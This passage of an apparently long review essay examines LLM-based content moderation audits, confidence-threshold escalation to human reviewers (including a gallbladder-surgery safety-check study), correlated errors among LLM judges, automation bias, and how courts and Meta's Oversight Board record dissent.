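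Some of the change could be chance variation between runs. On the random sample, the Ambiguity Index was 18.3% in the main run and between 22.2% and 22.8% in four further runs with different randomness settings. The fall of 10.8 points is much larger than that variation, but the last 1.4 points, from descriptions to full text, may be due to chance.

The experiment shows that rule text changes the auditor's verdicts. It doesn't show that moderators would agree more often, although Röttger and colleagues' experiment with detailed guidelines suggests they would. r/AskReddit is also unusual because it has refined its rules for over a decade. A community that wrote long rules in a hurry might introduce contradictions.

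Nobody appears to have repeated the audit on another platform. The nearest independent test of rule detail is by Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and had models judge them with different amounts of policy text. Detailed rules raised F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts models flagged, which brought some models closer to the human rate. Yet 95–96% of decisions stayed the same whichever policy text a model received. Both studies suggest that detail matters mainly for a minority of unclear cases, although Majumdar and colleagues measured agreement with human labels, not defensibility.

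### A gate for automation

O'Herlihy and Català propose letting the model act alone only in communities where the Defensibility Index is at least 90% and the Ambiguity Index at most 15%. People would review the model's decisions everywhere else. A community needs at least 25 audited decisions to qualify, and only 270 of 4,565 had that many. By the paper's count, these requirements would leave 78.6% of decisions automated.

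The paper states that the gate lowers the rate of indefensible decisions from 5.66% to 2.72% and calls this a 64.9% risk reduction. But those rates give a reduction of (5.66 − 2.72) / 5.66, or 52%.

The larger figure seems to include decisions that the gate takes away from the model. A starting rate of 6.08% reproduces the stated reduction at every threshold the researchers tried. On that basis, the model would make 608 indefensible decisions in 10,000 without the gate. With the gate, it would make only 7,740 of them, and 2.76% of those 7,740 decisions, or 214, would be indefensible. That is 65% fewer indefensible decisions, partly because the model decides less often. The calculation leaves out the mistakes that people will make on the other 2,260 decisions.

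Even the 52% is probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the gate's thresholds and measured its effect on the same decisions. A community passes because the auditor found few indefensible decisions there, so the rate among passing communities was bound to be low. Small communities can also pass by chance. If 85% of a model's decisions in a community are defensible in the long run, at least 23 out of 25 will be defensible about a quarter of the time, which meets the 90% threshold. To test the gate, researchers would have to select communities using one set of decisions and count the indefensible decisions in a later set.

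The gate also passes or rejects whole communities. A community can pass even if 15 of every 100 of its decisions are ambiguous, and the model will then decide all 15 without a person.

For individual decisions, O'Herlihy and Català offer a score called the Probabilistic Defensibility Signal. It uses the probability p that the auditor gives to its chosen level and the probability v that it gives to "yes" on the inverse check. A third term has almost no weight, so the score is approximately

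S = exp(0.63 × ln p − 0.36 × v)

The researchers interpret S as the probability that a decision is not indefensible. But p is high whenever the auditor is sure of its verdict, even if the verdict is "indefensible". If p and v are both 1, S is 0.70. The average S for decisions that the auditor called indefensible was about 0.71. Anyone who took the score literally would think a decision the auditor firmly rejected was probably fine. A cut-off such as 0.90 can still help pick out doubtful decisions, since defensible ones scored about 0.90 on average.

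### Ambiguity mixed with error

The Ambiguity Index has a similar flaw, because it counts plain errors as ambiguous cases. On the random sample, the inverse check returned "yes" for about 2% of clearly defensible decisions, 60% of plausibly defensible ones and 86–91% of indefensible ones. If a model removes a harmless question about teachers, the rules support the opposite decision, so "yes" is the right answer, even though the rule isn't ambiguous. Indefensible decisions make up about a third of the index.

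O'Herlihy and Català sort their 270 communities into three groups. The table's last column gives an estimate of how much of each group's Ambiguity Index comes from indefensible decisions, assuming the inverse check returns "yes" for 88% of them, as it did in the random sample.

| Group, in the paper's terms | Communities | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index | Points from indefensible decisions |
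|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned autonomy | 165 | 96.8% | 7.0% | About 3 |
| Normative complexity | 65 | 92.2% | 23.0% | About 7 |
| Policy gaps | 40 | 67.7% | 36.0% | About 28 |

In the 40 communities with the highest Ambiguity Index, most of the index probably reflects bad decisions. Moderators there who rewrote their rules to reduce it would be fixing the wrong thing. The flaw also affects the gate, because the ambiguity threshold determines which communities pass. Raising the required Defensibility Index from 85% to 90% did not change the results.

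The index would be more useful if it counted a case only when both decisions were defensible. Another option is to ask whether the rules lead to a single outcome before anyone proposes a decision. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how models apply moderation rules to images and text, does this by labelling each case as decidable or underdetermined. A wrong decision on a decidable case then counts as an error and adds nothing to the measure of ambiguity.

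### How far to trust the auditor

All these figures depend on one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. According to an appendix, the same model both made and audited the decisions in the balanced sample. O'Herlihy and Català acknowledge that an auditor built on the same model as the decision-maker may be too ready to justify its decisions. They also accept that readers may suspect that the indices measure only the auditor's preferences, and they give four replies.

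Contrary to one reply, an auditor biased towards the model's decisions would find them defensible, so the Defensibility Index would be high rather than low.

They also point to the r/AskReddit experiment, in which the verdicts changed with the rule text. This shows that the auditor's judgements of ambiguity depend partly on the rules. The experiment is weaker evidence for its judgements of defensibility, which barely changed. The same result would appear if the auditor accepted nearly everything.

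Another reply is that decisions the auditor labels ambiguous also have less stable defensibility scores. But both measures come from the same model, so one misreading of a comment could affect both.

The most useful check was a survey in which 121 people rated 30 cases. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's, which is encouraging, but with 30 cases the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The survey also can't confirm that 92.3% of decisions are defensible, because people might rank the cases much as the auditor does and still accept far fewer of the decisions.

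The auditor isn't always consistent. The researchers ran it 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, half of them chosen because its earlier verdicts had looked unstable. In 44 cases, it called the decision indefensible in more than 10% but fewer than 90% of the runs. The instability changed little when the researchers increased the randomness of the model's output, and they attribute it mainly to ambiguous rules. It could also come from the auditor's own limitations, such as difficulty recognizing sarcasm. In a separate test, the method caught most deliberately bad inputs, but some invalid justifications passed.

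A different auditor might give different results. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five models judged whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules, adapted from the principles the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. Many of these rules are vaguer than a typical forum rule (one requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit"), so forum rules would probably cause less disagreement. The models generally disagreed less when they were all told to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading rules narrowly. An audit should therefore use several models from different developers, specify how they should read the rules, and report how often they disagree.

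### Norms that nobody wrote down

The auditor judged that about 6% of the decisions in the random sample matched the moderators' but had no support in the rules. It found 7.7% of all decisions indefensible, so roughly three quarters of the decisions it rejected matched the moderators'. Either moderators often ignore their own rules, or the auditor misreads the rules or misses legitimate grounds that moderators rely on.

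Unwritten norms are an ordinary part of moderation. *Coordination and Collaboration* (2022), a study of volunteer moderators on the live-streaming site Twitch, defines the standard they apply as the written rules plus the implicit norms of the team and its community. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) cites earlier research that inferred Reddit's "hidden rules" from the language of comments that moderators had removed. A support group for bereaved people might remove jokes about funerals even if its rules don't mention humour. The auditor can take account of such a norm if it appears in the record of past decisions. Otherwise the auditor may call the removal indefensible, although most members would probably think it right.

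Written rules are often not enough to predict what moderators do. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million actions from the public logs of 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one in seven actions belonged to a case in which two moderators, sometimes including a bot, had taken opposite actions. The researchers gave six models a comment, a description of the community and its rules, and asked for the final decision. They averaged each model's F1 scores for approvals and removals, a measure on which guessing would get about 0.50. The best model scored 0.61 where human moderators hadn't disagreed and 0.51 where they had.

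Unwritten norms are only one possible reason for these low scores. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators had acted on the whole thread, so a comment's label may be unrelated to its content. This supports O'Herlihy and Català's view that agreement with moderators is a poor measure of a model's decisions. But Alipour and colleagues found that alignment between the model and moderators varied by community, which suggests that local norms matter.

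Some unwritten norms deserve no protection. Users can't follow or challenge a rule they have never seen, and a moderator can use an unstated norm to hide favouritism. A reasonable test is whether the moderators can state the norm, show that they apply it consistently, and defend it to the community. Moderators could use the audit to review the removals that matched their own decisions but had no support in the rules, then either write down the norm behind them or stop enforcing it.

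Models can also learn norms from examples. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that compares each new post with similar cases labelled by moderators and decides by a vote among their labels. When the policy changes, moderators update the affected cases' labels and reasons. In Majumdar and colleagues' test on random posts, the best method using past decisions did about as well as written policy (an F1 of 0.59 against 0.60), but cost about three times as much with the leading commercial models. Examples can convey norms that nobody has put into words, but they can also hide disagreement. The system in *Case as Judge*, for example, accepts the first batches of cases only when agreement on the labels exceeds 95%, and people revise the labels until it does.

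Critics of moderation by written policy object to more than missing norms. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that moderators also discuss hard cases, hear appeals and adapt as a community's norms change. They think a model should only assist people because it can't be held accountable for a decision. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, warn that a model may pick one meaning for a disputed term such as "hate speech" and so cut short the debate that would otherwise settle it. Both papers argue from principle and examples, and neither measures how often this harm occurs. The Reddit audit partly meets their concern because it flags ambiguous cases instead of hiding them, but the model would still decide those cases in communities that pass the gate.

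The gate could also influence how communities write their rules. O'Herlihy and Català say that Reddit keeps some rules broad on purpose, so that moderators can handle situations nobody foresaw. But a community that wants automation must lower its Ambiguity Index to 15%, and the easiest way may be to write narrower rules. Neumann and colleagues fear that communities will reword their guidelines so that a model can apply them. A bereavement group that replaced "be considerate" with a list of banned jokes might pass the gate, but its moderators would have no written ground for removing a cruel remark that wasn't on the list.

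## Trials of sending disputed cases to people

The Reddit gate assigns whole communities to a model or to people, whereas escalation usually works case by case. Escalation helps only if the system can identify which cases need a person and the person then decides better than the system would have. Researchers have studied the first condition much more than the second.

### Escalation by threshold

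The usual method gives each case a confidence score c between 0 and 1 and sets a threshold λ. The system decides cases where c is at least λ, and a person decides the rest.

Developers choose the threshold on a calibration set, which consists of cases with known answers that the system has not trained on. Suppose the set has 1,000 cases. With a threshold of 0.9, the system decides 500 of them and gets 15 wrong, an error rate of 3%. With a threshold of 0.7, it decides 800 and gets 64 wrong, or 8%. A developer who will accept 5% has to choose a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9.

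The 5% is an average over all the cases the system decides, so the system can stay within it while making most of its errors on one kind of case.

### A safety check for gallbladder surgery

Surgeons who remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery can injure the bile duct if they mistake it for the duct they mean to cut. Guidelines therefore recommend that they reach the "critical view of safety" before they place the first clip. To do so, they must clear the fat and fibrous tissue from a small triangular area, separate the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and see that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder.

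Xiang, Yu and Xu (*When accuracy hides risk*, 2026) studied software that monitors the operation and either confirms that the surgeon has reached this view or prompts the surgeon to verify it. They used 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries, each showing the 90 seconds before the surgeon placed the first clip. Three experts from a pool of twenty rated each video.

A video counts as sound if, for each of the three criteria, at least two raters said the surgeon met it. All other videos are insufficient. An insufficient video is disputed if one rater accepted it on all three criteria, and clear if no rater did. Of the 495 insufficient videos in the training data, 135 (27%) were disputed.

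The dangerous error is a false confirmation, in which the software confirms an insufficient video. Standard calibration sets the threshold so that the software confirms about 10% of insufficient videos.

### Why the errors fall on disputed videos

Xiang and colleagues prove that this standard method concentrates its errors on disputed videos. This happens because of how videos are labelled. Suppose 12 of the 20 experts would accept a video. A random panel of three will still call it insufficient about a third of the time, usually with one member accepting it. The table gives the chances for three levels of support.

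| Experts out of 20 who would accept the video | Chance that a panel of three calls it sound | If the panel calls it insufficient, chance that one member accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 27% |
| 6 | 20% | 60% |
| 12 | 66% | 86% |

A good system learns to rank videos by how many experts would accept them, since this is the best predictor of which videos are sufficient. But insufficient videos with more expert support are also more likely to be disputed, so those near the top of the ranking are mostly disputed. A threshold that allows a fixed share of false confirmations therefore lets through mainly disputed videos among the insufficient ones.

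The theorem compares all rules that falsely confirm the same average share of insufficient videos. The rule that confirms the most sound videos also falsely confirms the most disputed ones, and its error rate on disputed videos is at least as high as its average error rate. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the most sensitive test at a fixed rate of false alarms. Ranking videos by expert support gives the most sensitive test for sound videos, but also for disputed videos among the insufficient ones, which a safety check should avoid confirming.

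The trade-off also follows from simple arithmetic:

average rate = 0.27 × disputed rate + 0.73 × clear rate

If a better system cuts its false confirmations of clear videos from 6% to 3% while the average stays at 10%, the rate for disputed videos has to rise from 21% to 29%.

The theorem assumes that the panel is effectively a random draw from the pool, that the video itself determines how many experts would accept it, and that the panel's vote count sets the label. The real data only approximate these conditions. An automated system assigned the raters, but nobody describes the assignment as random. The official label takes a separate majority for each criterion, so 7 of the 46 test videos that only one rater fully accepted still count as sound.

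According to a second theorem, the problem gets worse as systems become more accurate, if the less accurate systems are just noisier versions of the more accurate ones. The evidence for this is weaker. Across 11 versions of the software, accuracy and the disputed error rate had a rank correlation of 0.89, but the 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. In the final test, the less accurate of two systems falsely confirmed 12 disputed videos, and the more accurate one falsely confirmed 8.

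The system may be marked wrong for agreeing with the whole pool of experts instead of with three of them. Xiang and colleagues estimate that most of the pool would reject 56% of the disputed videos confirmed by a system about as accurate as theirs, but only 23% of those confirmed by an ideal system. Many of an ideal system's "false" confirmations would therefore match the majority of all twenty experts, and calling them errors seems harsh. Xiang and colleagues reply that a new panel would still reject 39% of them, and that a safety check should not reassure a surgeon when so many experts would object. This is a reasonable standard for a safety check, but it depends on how much dissent one chooses to tolerate.

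### Protecting a group of cases

Xiang and colleagues' remedy is to set a separate error limit for disputed videos. The rule starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it step by step. At each step, it counts the false confirmations k among the n calibration videos in a group and calculates

p = P(a binomial count with n trials and a 10% error rate is at most k)

A small p means that so few errors would be unlikely if the true rate were above 10%. The rule relaxes the threshold only while p is at most 0.10 for every protected group. The groups include all insufficient videos, the disputed ones, and videos from particular countries and equipment makers. The rule also limits confirmations made before the raters could see the safe view.

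If the calibration videos are representative and independent, there is at least a 90% chance that all of these error rates are within 10%.

Each group therefore needs at least 22 calibration cases. If the software makes no errors in a group of n cases, p is 0.9ⁿ, the chance that a system with a 10% error rate would make no errors in n cases. This is 0.109 for n = 21, which is too high, and 0.098 for n = 22. A group with one error needs 38 cases. For a group with no errors, the minimum rises to 45 cases for a 5% limit and 230 for a 1% limit.

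The 135 disputed training videos were enough for the 10% limit, but the rule could allow at most eight (6%) false confirmations among them. This safety margin is one reason the rule confirms so few videos. A dataset that publishes only majority labels can't support such a rule.

### What the test found

Xiang and colleagues fixed their thresholds and analysis plan before they downloaded the labels for the 300 test videos. The plan had no independent timestamp.

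| | Standard rule | Protected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed videos falsely confirmed | 8 of 39 (21%) | 2 of 39 (5%) |
| Clear insufficient videos falsely confirmed | 17 of 199 (9%) | 5 of 199 (3%) |
| Sound videos confirmed in time | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Sound videos confirmed too early | 7 of 62 (11%) | 2 of 62 (3%) |
| Confirmations that were of sound videos | 29 of 54 (54%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

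The standard rule met its guarantee on average, wrongly confirming 10.5% of all insufficient videos, but its rate for disputed videos was about twice as high, at 21%. With only 39 disputed videos, the rates for that group are imprecise. The 95% interval for the standard rule runs from 9% to 37%. The protected rule's true rate could plausibly be as high as 15%, so the test doesn't prove that the rule stays within its limit.

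The protected rule made fewer errors mainly by confirming less. Once the surgeon is operating, it is just a higher threshold applied to every video, and it cut false confirmations of clear and disputed videos by similar proportions. Its confirmations were no more likely to be correct than the standard rule's, and nearly half were of insufficient videos. A surgeon would be wrong to rely on a confirmation under either rule.

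A less strict method also limited errors for each group, but only on average over possible calibration sets. It confirmed 11 of the 62 sound videos in time and falsely confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed ones. Xiang and colleagues ran this comparison after seeing the test labels. When they resampled the training data, the less strict method broke at least one limit in 32% of calibrations, compared with 1.6% for the protected rule.

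The software could have been less cautious if it had been able to identify disputed videos. Xiang and colleagues trained a model to predict rater disagreement, but it separated disputed from sound videos only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.63). Borgohain and Mariathas had similar trouble predicting which medical answers physicians would disagree about.

### Agreement among models as a reason to skip review

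One shortcut is to ask several models and call in a person only when they disagree, which relies on the models making independent mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference items with 100 human ratings each, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the human majority.

The models often made the same mistakes. Kohli summarised this with a formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth, where r is the average correlation between their errors:

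effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more barely helps, because the equivalent number can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges there are. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Kohli estimates that about 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges were independent. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible, because many of the items divided the human raters, but that would be even more reason for a person to review them. The spread of the models' votes had a correlation of only 0.30 with the spread of human votes, so agreement among models is weak evidence that people agree.

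Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found less overlap among ten other judges, which together gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. When they accounted for shared errors, up to 28% of their comparisons no longer showed a significant difference between two systems. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

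Repeated answers from one model have the same weakness. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a small language model answer each medical exam question eight times. On one set of questions, all eight answers agreed in 746 cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 100 of them (13.4%). On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Wang and colleagues then challenged the unanimous answers by having the model search for documents that supported a different answer, read them and answer again. Across three sets of questions, this changed 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. If these rates applied to the 746 cases, the challenge would flag 14 to 27 of the 100 wrong answers and 21 to 36 right ones, leaving at least 73 wrong answers unflagged.

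Combining this challenge with a check on whether the eight explanations support one another worked better. The system could then answer 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%, and leave the rest to a clinician. But the guaranteed limit on its error rate was 15%, higher than the 13.4% it would have had by answering everything.

Agreement is better evidence that an answer is correct when a model's errors are spread over many different answers. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) works out the condition. If wrong answers always divide evenly among three alternatives, no wrong answer can receive more than a third of the votes, so any answer with more than a third must be right. But if all the errors fall on one alternative, even a very large majority can be wrong.

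All wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same, so agreement alone can't show that a decision to remove a comment or confirm a surgical view is correct.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested models on computer-drawn charts, redrawing each chart in eight styles without changing its data. They also trained one model on its own majority answers. In all five training runs, its answers became more consistent on new types of chart, but the accuracy of its majority answer fell by 10 to 27 percentage points. Rewarding a model for consistency may therefore make consistency useless as a warning signal.

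Disagreement among models is still a useful reason to call in a person. In Kohli's study, the majority answer was right 63% of the time when the models disagreed, compared with 91% when they were unanimous. But a large panel will often disagree about easy cases too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases. Sending all of those cases to people would waste most of the reviewers' time.

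Teams should therefore also check some cases on which the models agree. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking a panel's riskier approvals against source documents. Having people review a random sample of unanimous cases would also show how often the models are all wrong.

### A guarantee of agreement with people

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a guarantee for LLM judges that compare two chatbot replies or summaries. The user chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and the method finds a confidence threshold that meets it:

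P(judge's choice = human label, given that the judge decides) ≥ 0.85

The statement holds with 90% probability over the choice of calibration set, provided that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues used about 500 calibration cases and the same kind of binomial calculation as the surgical study.

The method needs an accurate confidence score, but the models' own scores were poor. On one benchmark, GPT-4-turbo's confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by an average of about 22 percentage points. Jung and colleagues showed the model examples of several people's past choices, had it predict what each would prefer, and used the agreement among these predictions as the score. This reduced the gap to about 10 points.

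A small, cheap model judges each case first. If it isn't confident enough, the case goes to a larger model, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no judgement. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, GPT-4 alone agreed with the human label about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the method judged 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. The other 37% of cases would still need a person to judge them, but the study did not send them to one.

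The guarantee means less than it seems when people disagree. When a case has several human ratings, the human label is the majority's choice, however narrow the majority. In the main Chatbot Arena test, each case had only one human rating, so the guarantee covered only agreement with that one person.

Jung and colleagues later collected three to five ratings per case for a separate check. On average, 90% of raters chose the majority option on the cases the system judged, compared with 82% on those it declined. The system therefore tended to decline disputed cases, but the difference was modest. If a judge matches the majority 90% of the time on the cases the system judged, and its mistakes are no more common on close cases, it would agree with a randomly chosen rater only about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.902 + 0.1 × 0.098).

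The guarantee is also an average over the judged cases. If a fifth of them are disputed, a judge could choose the minority's answer on half of those and still reach 90% agreement overall. A team could set a separate limit for disputed cases, as Xiang and colleagues did, but it would need several ratings for each calibration case to identify the disputed ones.

### What reviewers do with a system's advice

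None of these studies tested what happens when a person receives the escalated cases. No surgeon used Xiang and colleagues' software, and Wang and colleagues did not ask clinicians to review the withheld answers. The evidence on reviewers comes from other experiments. Most of them gave people a system's advice on cases that were not selected for disagreement.

These experiments often find automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice despite good evidence that it is wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in which physicians who saw incorrect suggestions from a language model diagnosed cases 14 percentage points less accurately. The physicians had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the suggestions.

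Experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
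| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He used evidence of this kind to argue that the policies rely on people to judge how good an algorithm's advice is and recognise when to override it, which people mostly cannot do well. He also argued that such policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe and letting agencies and vendors blame the person who was supposed to catch the errors. Green would require an agency to show that its proposed form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review.

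Later research partly supports him. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But when people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. This favours escalation in principle, since escalation should send people the cases they judge more accurately than the AI.

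A large trial also shows that a threshold can direct human attention well. Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women in Swedish breast screening to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading guided by an AI risk score. In the AI group, two radiologists read the highest-risk scans and one read the rest. Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the standard group, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

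The trial is the kind of evidence Green asks for, so it does not refute him. It has limited relevance to disputed cases, because a biopsy can confirm cancer and a radiologist read every scan. The radiologists also saw the AI's markings, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the threshold and how much from the advice.

### When review helps

A simple calculation shows what useful review requires. Let e be the share of escalated cases that the system would get wrong, c the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and b the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. Review reduces errors if

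e × c > (1 − e) × b

Suppose the system would be wrong on 30 of 100 escalated cases. A reviewer who corrects half of the wrong decisions and spoils a tenth of the right ones fixes 15 and spoils 7. If the reviewer defers to the system so often that they correct only 20% of its wrong decisions, they fix 6 and still spoil 7, so review adds more errors than it removes.

Judging by the rates in the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists would improve on the system's suggestions only if more than about 28% of those suggestions were wrong, and inexperienced radiologists only if more than half were. Selecting the right cases can't make up for a reviewer who mostly follows the system's advice.

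Reviewers should therefore judge a case before they see the system's answer. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first took no longer over the task, but were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. An independent first judgement can therefore raise b as well as c. Judging first works best if reviewers then see the system's reasons and have to answer them, as in the two-round procedure for raters.

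What reviewers see when they receive a case also matters. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people treated related signals as independent, so telling a reviewer that nine out of nine models agree would probably make the evidence seem stronger than it is. They also cite work on panels of AI advisers in which a single dissenting adviser made people conform less, while wider disagreement confused them. A short statement of the best objection may be more useful than a list of votes.

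Reviewers also need enough time for each case, and the escalation threshold affects how much they get. If a platform makes 10,000 decisions a day and escalates 20% of them, reviewers who spend two minutes on each case need about 67 hours, or nearly ten people working seven hours each. With four people, each case gets 50 seconds. Lowering the threshold to send them fewer cases may then produce better decisions, even though the system decides more cases alone. People who get too many requests can also learn to ignore them. The protected surgical rule withheld confirmation from 285 of the 300 test videos, including 54 of the 62 sound ones, and Xiang and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue.

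If reviewers can't overrule the system, c is zero however good their judgement is. Permission alone may not be enough, because reviewers who must justify overrides but not approvals have a reason to approve. Requiring a short reason for both would remove that difference. Reviewers also need to be able to send a case to the rule's owner when the rule is the problem.

Finally, reviewers need feedback to learn when to trust the system. A team can mix in cases with known answers, some with a wrong suggestion from the system, and tell reviewers afterwards how they did. The results also let the team estimate c and b. Disputed cases have no known answer, so the team can instead tell reviewers how colleagues independently decided the same case, whether an appeal succeeded, or how the owner of the rule settled the question.

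## How institutions record dissent and revise decisions

When a reviewer settles a disputed case, the same dispute will come back in later cases unless somebody records the losing argument and has the power to change the rule. Courts, Meta's Oversight Board and the organisations that publish reviews of medical evidence have working procedures for at least part of this. Several newer schemes for AI systems exist only as proposals or prototypes, and nobody has yet tested them on real disputes.

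### What a published dissent does

When appeal court judges disagree, the majority's decision binds the parties, but in many countries the minority can publish their reasons in a dissenting opinion. Gaffney's *The Importance of Dissent and the Imperative of Judicial Civility* quotes Charles Evans Hughes, a Chief Justice of the United States, who called a dissent an appeal "to the intelligence of a future day".

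One such appeal began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Betts v. Brady* (1942). Betts, an unemployed farmhand charged with robbery in Maryland, asked the judge to appoint a lawyer because he couldn't afford one. The judge refused because the county did this only in murder and rape cases. Betts defended himself, lost, and was sentenced to eight years in prison.

The Constitution's Sixth Amendment already entitled poor defendants to a lawyer in federal trials. The question was whether the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires states to respect "due process of law", gave them the same right in state trials. Six of the nine judges said it did not. They reviewed state laws and concluded that most states treated the appointment of lawyers as a policy choice rather than a fundamental right. A state therefore had to provide a lawyer only if special circumstances would make the trial unfair without one.

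Justice Hugo Black dissented, and two colleagues joined him. He believed that the Fourteenth Amendment applied the Sixth to the states, but acknowledged that no majority of the Court had ever accepted this. So he also argued that Betts should win under the majority's own test, because a trial without a lawyer exposes innocent people to conviction merely for being poor. In an appendix, he sorted the 48 states by whether they provided a lawyer in serious cases that did not carry the death penalty. Thirty-five provided one on request, and nine had no clear rule. Courts in two others had hinted that they would side with Maryland, and only Maryland and Texas had rejected a requirement to provide one.

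Both sides examined much the same state laws. The majority asked whether states considered a lawyer a fundamental right, while Black asked whether they provided one. A record of the 6–3 vote alone would not have preserved that difference.

In 1963, the Court heard the case of Clarence Earl Gideon. A Florida court had refused him a lawyer and sentenced him to five years for breaking into a poolroom. The U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary* notes that the judges overruled *Betts* unanimously and that Black wrote the opinion. He used the narrower argument from his dissent. In FindLaw's text of *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the Court accepts the premise in *Betts* that states must respect rights essential to a fair trial, and finds only that the *Betts* majority was wrong to exclude the right to a lawyer from those rights.

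The dissent was one of several causes of this change. When the U.S. Supreme Court explained why it was reconsidering the question, it mentioned that a divided Court had decided *Betts* and that controversy and litigation had continued ever since. But Justice Harlan, who agreed with the result, pointed out that the special-circumstances rule had been weakening for years. He could find no case after 1950 in which the Court had ruled that such circumstances were lacking. Twenty-two states also filed a joint brief supporting Gideon, and only Black and one other judge remained from the Court of 1942. Black's dissent gave the new judges a worked-out alternative, though they might have reached it on their own. Because the dissent is a famous success, it can't show how often later courts adopt one.

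### The case against publishing dissents

According to a speech published by the U.S. Supreme Court, French courts and the European Court of Justice issue unsigned judgments and do not disclose whether the judges disagreed, while the European Court of Human Rights publishes signed dissents. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court began to allow dissenting opinions only in 1970, almost twenty years after it was set up. In *Dissenting opinions in the Supreme Courts of the Member States*, a study for the European Parliament, Raffaelli weighs the advantages and disadvantages of dissenting opinions and considers whether they would suit the European Court of Justice.

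One objection is that dissents weaken a court's authority. The American judge Learned Hand thought visible disunity was disastrous, because people respect a court partly for appearing united. Dissents also take time to write and can sour relations between judges who have to work together for years. Another objection is that signed dissents could make judges less independent. Judges of the European Court of Justice serve six-year terms that their governments can choose not to renew, and a signed dissent would show a government how its judge had voted.

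Hiding a close vote to protect a court's authority misleads lawyers about how settled the law is. The objection about independence is harder to answer, and it applies equally to raters whose employer or government may dislike their views. But that objection is to publishing names, so a court or a team that collects ratings can still publish the reasons for a minority view without saying who held it.

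### Unsigned minority views at Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began accepting cases in October 2020, reviews decisions about posts on Meta's platforms. Users can appeal to the Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. Under the Board's charter, a panel drafts each decision and a majority of all members must approve it. Meta must carry out the ruling on the post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta may reject these recommendations but must respond to them publicly.

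Few disputes get that far, because the Board chooses its own cases. By the end of 2021, it had received more than a million appeals and published 20 decisions, according to its first annual report.

When members disagree, the Board explains in its published decision what "a minority" thought, usually without giving names or a vote count. In April 2021, for example, the Board upheld the removal of a Dutch video in which adults wore blackface to portray Zwarte Piet, a traditional character. The minority saw too little evidence that this video would cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Readers can tell that the members disagreed about evidence of harm, but not whether one member or several held the minority view, or whether the same members are repeatedly outvoted.

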